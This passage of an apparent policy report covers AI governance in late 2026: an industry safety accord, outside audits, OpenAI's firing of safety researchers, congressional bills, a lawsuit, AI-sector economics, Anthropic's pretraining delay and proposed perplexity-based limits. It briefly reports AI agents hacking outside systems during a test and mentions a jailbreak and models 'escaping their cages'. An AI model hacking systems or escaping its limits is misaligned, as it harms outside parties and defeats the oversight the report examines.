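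Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Critics of self-regulation can point to the companies' record. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Any voluntary promise can become hard to keep when a competitor makes progress.

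Another weakness is that the auditors' findings go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires publishing them or showing them to the government. The accord may therefore improve a company's own decisions without informing officials. Nobody yet knows how to be certain of keeping the promise about hacking, which makes the January standards important. But a company can reasonably promise to isolate its tests from the internet and stop them when an alarm goes off, and an auditor can check whether it does.

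California's SB 53 could give the accord some legal force. If a company writes the four commitments into the safety framework that the law requires it to publish, breaking them becomes a violation with a fine of up to $1 million. The company could later weaken the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. To judge how seriously a signatory takes the accord, officials could start by checking whether its framework includes the commitments.

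### What makes an outside audit worth having

An auditor needs access to records that could make the company look bad. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how well it investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. Their report gave a valuable account of the agents' behaviour but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the site, contained little about OpenAI's "organizational failures". An audit under the accord would have to examine those failures, because it is meant to find out whether the company's controls work.

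Auditors' independence is harder to arrange, because few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. A developer that chooses its auditor can also replace one that asks too many questions. California has begun to address this with two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

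The register will not exist until two years after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors, so companies will at first choose auditors from an unsupervised market. SB 53 does not require audits either. It only requires a company's framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors.

Payment creates a similar problem, because an auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to be lenient. New York's new office charges all large developers a share of its costs. A government could pay auditors from a similar fund and assign them to companies, so that developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Auditors would lose some of the trust that comes from a long relationship with a client, and companies might show them less. That trade-off seems acceptable, provided that auditors have a legal right to see the records.

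Auditors and the employees who talk to them need to be able to speak freely. An auditor whose contract lets the client approve every sentence can tell the public very little. It could accept limits on disclosing trade secrets and security details, but it should be free to state what it was not allowed to examine, as METR did when it reported that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

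On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

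The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company must be able to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the case can affect audits, because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell evaluators less. Evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations with staff, who know which records to ask for.

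SB 53 would not clearly protect such conversations. The law lists the people to whom a covered employee may safely report, and the list does not include outside evaluators like METR. An employee who reports to the attorney general has much better protection. If that employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. California is setting criteria for designated auditors and could add them to the list. Companies could protect these conversations now by naming in a contract the staff who may answer an auditor's questions without asking permission.

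### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would replace or extend the state rules. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes three of them and argues that mandatory standards are necessary.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. The imaginary developer with the wiped databases would probably have to report by 8 February. The bill would also cover dangerous capabilities discovered before anyone had used them to do harm, such as the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Of the reporting duties here, this one would have been the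 most useful to the officials who had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill in early 2026.

Moran and Lieu, a California Democrat, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. That ability helps only if someone notices the emergency and decides to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its test in June, but its staff decided this was unnecessary.

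The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the three bills. Its requirements would vary with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, continuing assessments, audits and reports on possible catastrophes. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want a uniform national standard, which would mean overriding at least some state law. Under its existing terms, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law takes precedence.

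Developers reasonably object to the growing number of different state rules. But Congress could solve much of the problem without overriding state law, because California and New York both let their officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. A company could then follow one procedure and send New York a copy of each report. Congress needs to override state reporting rules mainly if its own are weaker, so anyone judging the bill should compare its deadlines and its definition of an incident with those in New York's law.

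Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, a confidential draft of which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

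After the eighteen days of export controls, Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved before the government can block a model. But "imminent" is a very hard standard to meet for an ability nobody has used yet. In April 2026, officials might have struggled to prove that releasing Mythos Preview would lead to a catastrophe within days, even though a delay was sensible. A better rule would allow a short pause on weaker evidence and require a court's approval to extend it.

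### Lighter measures, a lawsuit and a British proposal

Some useful steps do not need a comprehensive law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that intelligence agencies share what they know about hackers and spies with AI companies, which cannot easily learn it on their own. It wants developers to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, so that outsiders can tell a fault from a design choice. It also proposes legal protection for outside researchers who test models, because a company can otherwise close their accounts or sue them.

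CSET also wants a secure line for employees to tell a government body when their company breaks its promises. This would suit the accord because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and a company that ignores the accord breaks no law. CSET suggests that paying whistleblowers may also be appropriate, since speaking out can end a career. These measures are inexpensive and could start soon, but most of them work only if companies cooperate, and full protection from retaliation would need legislation.

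On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. A judge may well hesitate to halt an entire field of research under a law about business conduct, and an order would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to dismiss it, the nonprofits could demand internal documents, from which the public might learn more than it has from any of the disclosure laws so far.

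On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because both the United States and China belong to the G20, the compact could reach developers that no American state can regulate. It would probably have no penalties, but a shared definition of an incident would help every country that receives reports, especially if it included stolen models and attacks that hurt nobody. Britain does not yet have a dedicated law requiring such disclosure. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a parliamentary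 committee asked for an AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first.

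## Commercial incentives and economic exposure

On 30 November 2026, the day Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. AI developers make money largely by selling better models sooner than their rivals do, so both the delay and the proposed limits go against their commercial interests.

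CNAS examined that business in its May 2026 paper on who will make money from AI. The paper draws on dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors and officials, so readers cannot check much of what the sources said. It presents its market scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions.

### How profit affects security

A developer has only a short time to earn money from a new model. CNAS notes that within a few months a rival usually releases a better closed model, and someone publishes an open-weight model about as good as the original. If that takes four months, a 30-day government review like the one in Executive Order 14409 uses up a quarter of the developer's time, unless rivals have to wait too. A developer that finds a problem just before a launch therefore has a strong reason to hope it is minor.

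Safeguards also cost money. According to reports cited by CNAS, they use 5% to 16% of the computing power used to run leading models. A company that spends $10 billion a year running its models would therefore spend $500 million to $1.6 billion on safeguards, money that a less careful rival could use to lower its prices. Companies also have too little reason to guard against theft. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the developer may lose few customers, while banks and hospitals face attacks made with it.

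Cautious business customers could correct part of this, since people in the industry expect them to become the largest market. But these customers struggle to tell which models are safe. Developers write their safety documents mainly for engineers, and some insurers have excluded AI from general liability policies because they cannot price the risk.

Chip companies want to sell everywhere, including China, but the US government wants to keep advanced chips from China. If it also withholds them from friendly countries, those countries may buy from the Chinese company Huawei instead, as many did when they built 5G mobile networks. CNAS proposes allowing sales to these countries if they secure their data centres and check who their customers are.

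A closed model is easier to charge for, but publishing a model's parameters can still make commercial sense if it draws users to the company's other products or makes a rival's closed model harder to sell. People outside the company bear most of the security risk of publication. CNAS cites an estimate that open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost roughly 90% less to use than closed ones.

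Finally, many AI companies depend on one another for money. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips as part of its deal. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. CNAS warns that such deals can exaggerate demand and spread one company's troubles to the rest. These investments might also discourage an investor from reporting a developer's faults, though Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported the Fable jailbreak.

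### Scenarios, proposals and a test

CNAS considers three ways the market could develop. If one company dominated, it could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states, but the government could hardly regulate a company everyone relied on. If capable models were cheap and available everywhere, no company could abuse its power, but export controls would fail and careful developers would lose business to careless ones. CNAS thinks a small group of strong competitors is most likely. Officials can negotiate with a small group, as they did for the White House Accord, and customers can change suppliers if one behaves badly. Changing suppliers can be slow, however, as when the Pentagon needed more than half a year to replace Claude.

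CNAS opposes rigid rules because AI changes faster than agencies can write them. It would first build on American strength in chips and data centres, and attach security conditions to approvals. It would then make the market reward safety through compulsory disclosure of severe risks, clearer legal liability, cheaper insurance for careful companies, and government purchasing. It also wants security reviews of Chinese models, support for American open-weight models, and guidance on when competition law allows developers to share safety information.

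CNAS expects agencies to demand high safety standards that private buyers then copy. In 2026 the Pentagon did nearly the reverse when it asked OpenAI for a tool that rarely refused requests and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits. CNAS had recognised the danger that governments may press companies to relax their safeguards. Government purchasing would support safety more reliably if a body other than the buyer, such as CAISI, wrote the minimum standards.

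### AI in the 2026 economy

Spending on AI now affects the whole American economy, so officials have reason to watch the industry's finances as well as its models. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes an upward revision of that figure to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. It is harder to say how much of the 4.3% came from AI. The official accounts record computers, software and buildings, whatever their purpose, and imports complicate the sum:

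GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Total spending on AI equipment therefore overstates how much that spending adds to growth.

Share prices fell while the economy was growing. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Anthropic's shares, which the company had recently sold to the public at $83, dipped below that price in late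 November (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). After the DeepSeek scare of January 2025, Nvidia's shares had recovered as investors decided that cheaper AI might increase demand for chips. This time the Nasdaq was still near its November low on 4 December.

A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect, but chip sales were still rising. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, reported on 17 November, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. The developers that use the chips are in a weaker position. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, so the company spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Investor documents from the spring, which CNAS cites, projected that Anthropic would make a profit in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030.

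### If a supplier ran out of money

No major AI developer that the US government relies on has failed, so the effects of a failure are conjecture. If investors stopped covering its losses, a developer might first cut work that brings in no revenue, including some security and alignment research, and then stop paying for computing power. Data centre companies borrow large sums to buy chips, which lose value quickly because better ones appear about every year, so their lenders could recover less than they expected. Falling chip orders could also hurt the new American chip plants that Washington has subsidised to reduce its dependence on Taiwan.

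If the developer of an AI model it used went bankrupt, the Pentagon would have to keep its systems running and might have much less time to switch than it had with Claude. Creditors might also want to sell the model's parameters to the highest bidder, whom the government might not trust.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have other large businesses that would limit the damage, and a data centre can keep working under a new owner. The government could also pay to keep an important service running. But a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful, and officials may hesitate to punish a company they need.

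### What economic monitoring misses

The US government already watches several parts of the economy that matter here, though it designed none of these systems with AI developers in mind:

- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller stakes in sensitive ones. It does not review deals between American companies, such as Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, or a foreign customer's growing share of a developer's sales.
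- Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 limited American investment in Chinese AI. They banned investment in developers of models above 10²⁵ operations and required notice above 10²³, with stricter treatment of military and surveillance uses. DeepSeek's V3 fell between the two, so it would normally have required only notice. The rules also do little about a company like DeepSeek, whose founder said that money was not its problem.
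- The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other regulators to look for threats to the financial system. It can put a large financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, but an AI developer is not a financial company. Regulators see banks' loans to the industry more clearly than lending by private funds.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That figure cannot show how much of the increase AI caused, or which jobs it changed.

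Even the share of businesses that use AI is uncertain. CNAS cites a Census Bureau survey from early 2026 that put it at 18%, while data from the payments company Ramp suggested nearly 50%. Ramp's customers are unusually keen on new technology, so the Census figure is probably closer to the national share.

None of these systems would reliably warn the Pentagon that a supplier was three months from running out of cash. A contract could require the supplier to report its cash reserves and largest creditors in confidence. Anthropic's stock market listing also helps, because listed companies must publish regular accounts.

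### Would closer oversight slow a useful industry?

The case against more oversight is that AI is supporting growth and that delays also harm people, such as patients who wait longer for a new drug. Paperwork is also hardest on small companies, so it could protect big developers from competition. CNAS adds that rules written for today's products could block useful ones and still miss new dangers.

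These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical rules or long approval queues, but much weaker reasons to oppose confidential financial reports from a few large suppliers. Uncertainty also slows the industry, because some companies' lawyers and security staff already forbid most uses of AI when they cannot judge the risk or tell who would pay for an accident. Clear liability rules and trustworthy tests could make those companies more willing to buy.

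### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The essay also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to other projects, including alignment.

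Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run will probably do little to postpone dangerous abilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's middle estimate of the postponement as two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later run can benefit from six more weeks of improvements. The estimate depends on an uncertain model of how AI speeds up research. The group wants a much longer, international slowdown, but this delay still gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure its computers before this particular model exists. That is useful even if another dangerous model arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

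A smaller promise may matter more if Anthropic keeps repeating it. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that waiting this long each time would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. This result uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimate.

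Outsiders cannot tell how much income Anthropic gave up. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. That pause could cost the company more because it delays sales directly.

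Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argued in September that slowing frontier development creates a "moat" that protects the companies already at the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more balanced, concluding that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Even good motives would not remove the need for outside checks. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions by single companies.

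### OpenAI's proposed limits

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that companies hesitate to slow down alone because they may lose customers and staff to the others, even though all of them might be safer if they slowed down together. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

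An agreement could remove that disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of limits and put safeguards in place before passing each one. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress towards the limits, called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

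loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, so its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. When the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

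This has an advantage over a limit on training compute. DeepSeek showed that better methods can produce a strong model with far less compute, and those improvements would show up in the loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki also accepted some commercial risk by publishing figures that help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. If companies limited only pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement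 learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable.

Ivanov tested the first objection on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by roughly half at most, and perhaps by less, because companies would work harder on whatever the limit left out.

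Kaplan's objections are strong even though he works for a competitor. CAISI could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text, but a useful limit would also need to cover what models can do after all their training. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. CNAS's proposed guidance would protect shared safety practices, but officials would have to say whether it also covered a limit on what models can do.

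A ceiling could also save the companies money, since none would have to pay for a bigger training run just to keep up. The savings would be attractive when investors are nervous, which makes an agreement more plausible. But a deal among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a Chinese model might reach the ceiling within about a year.
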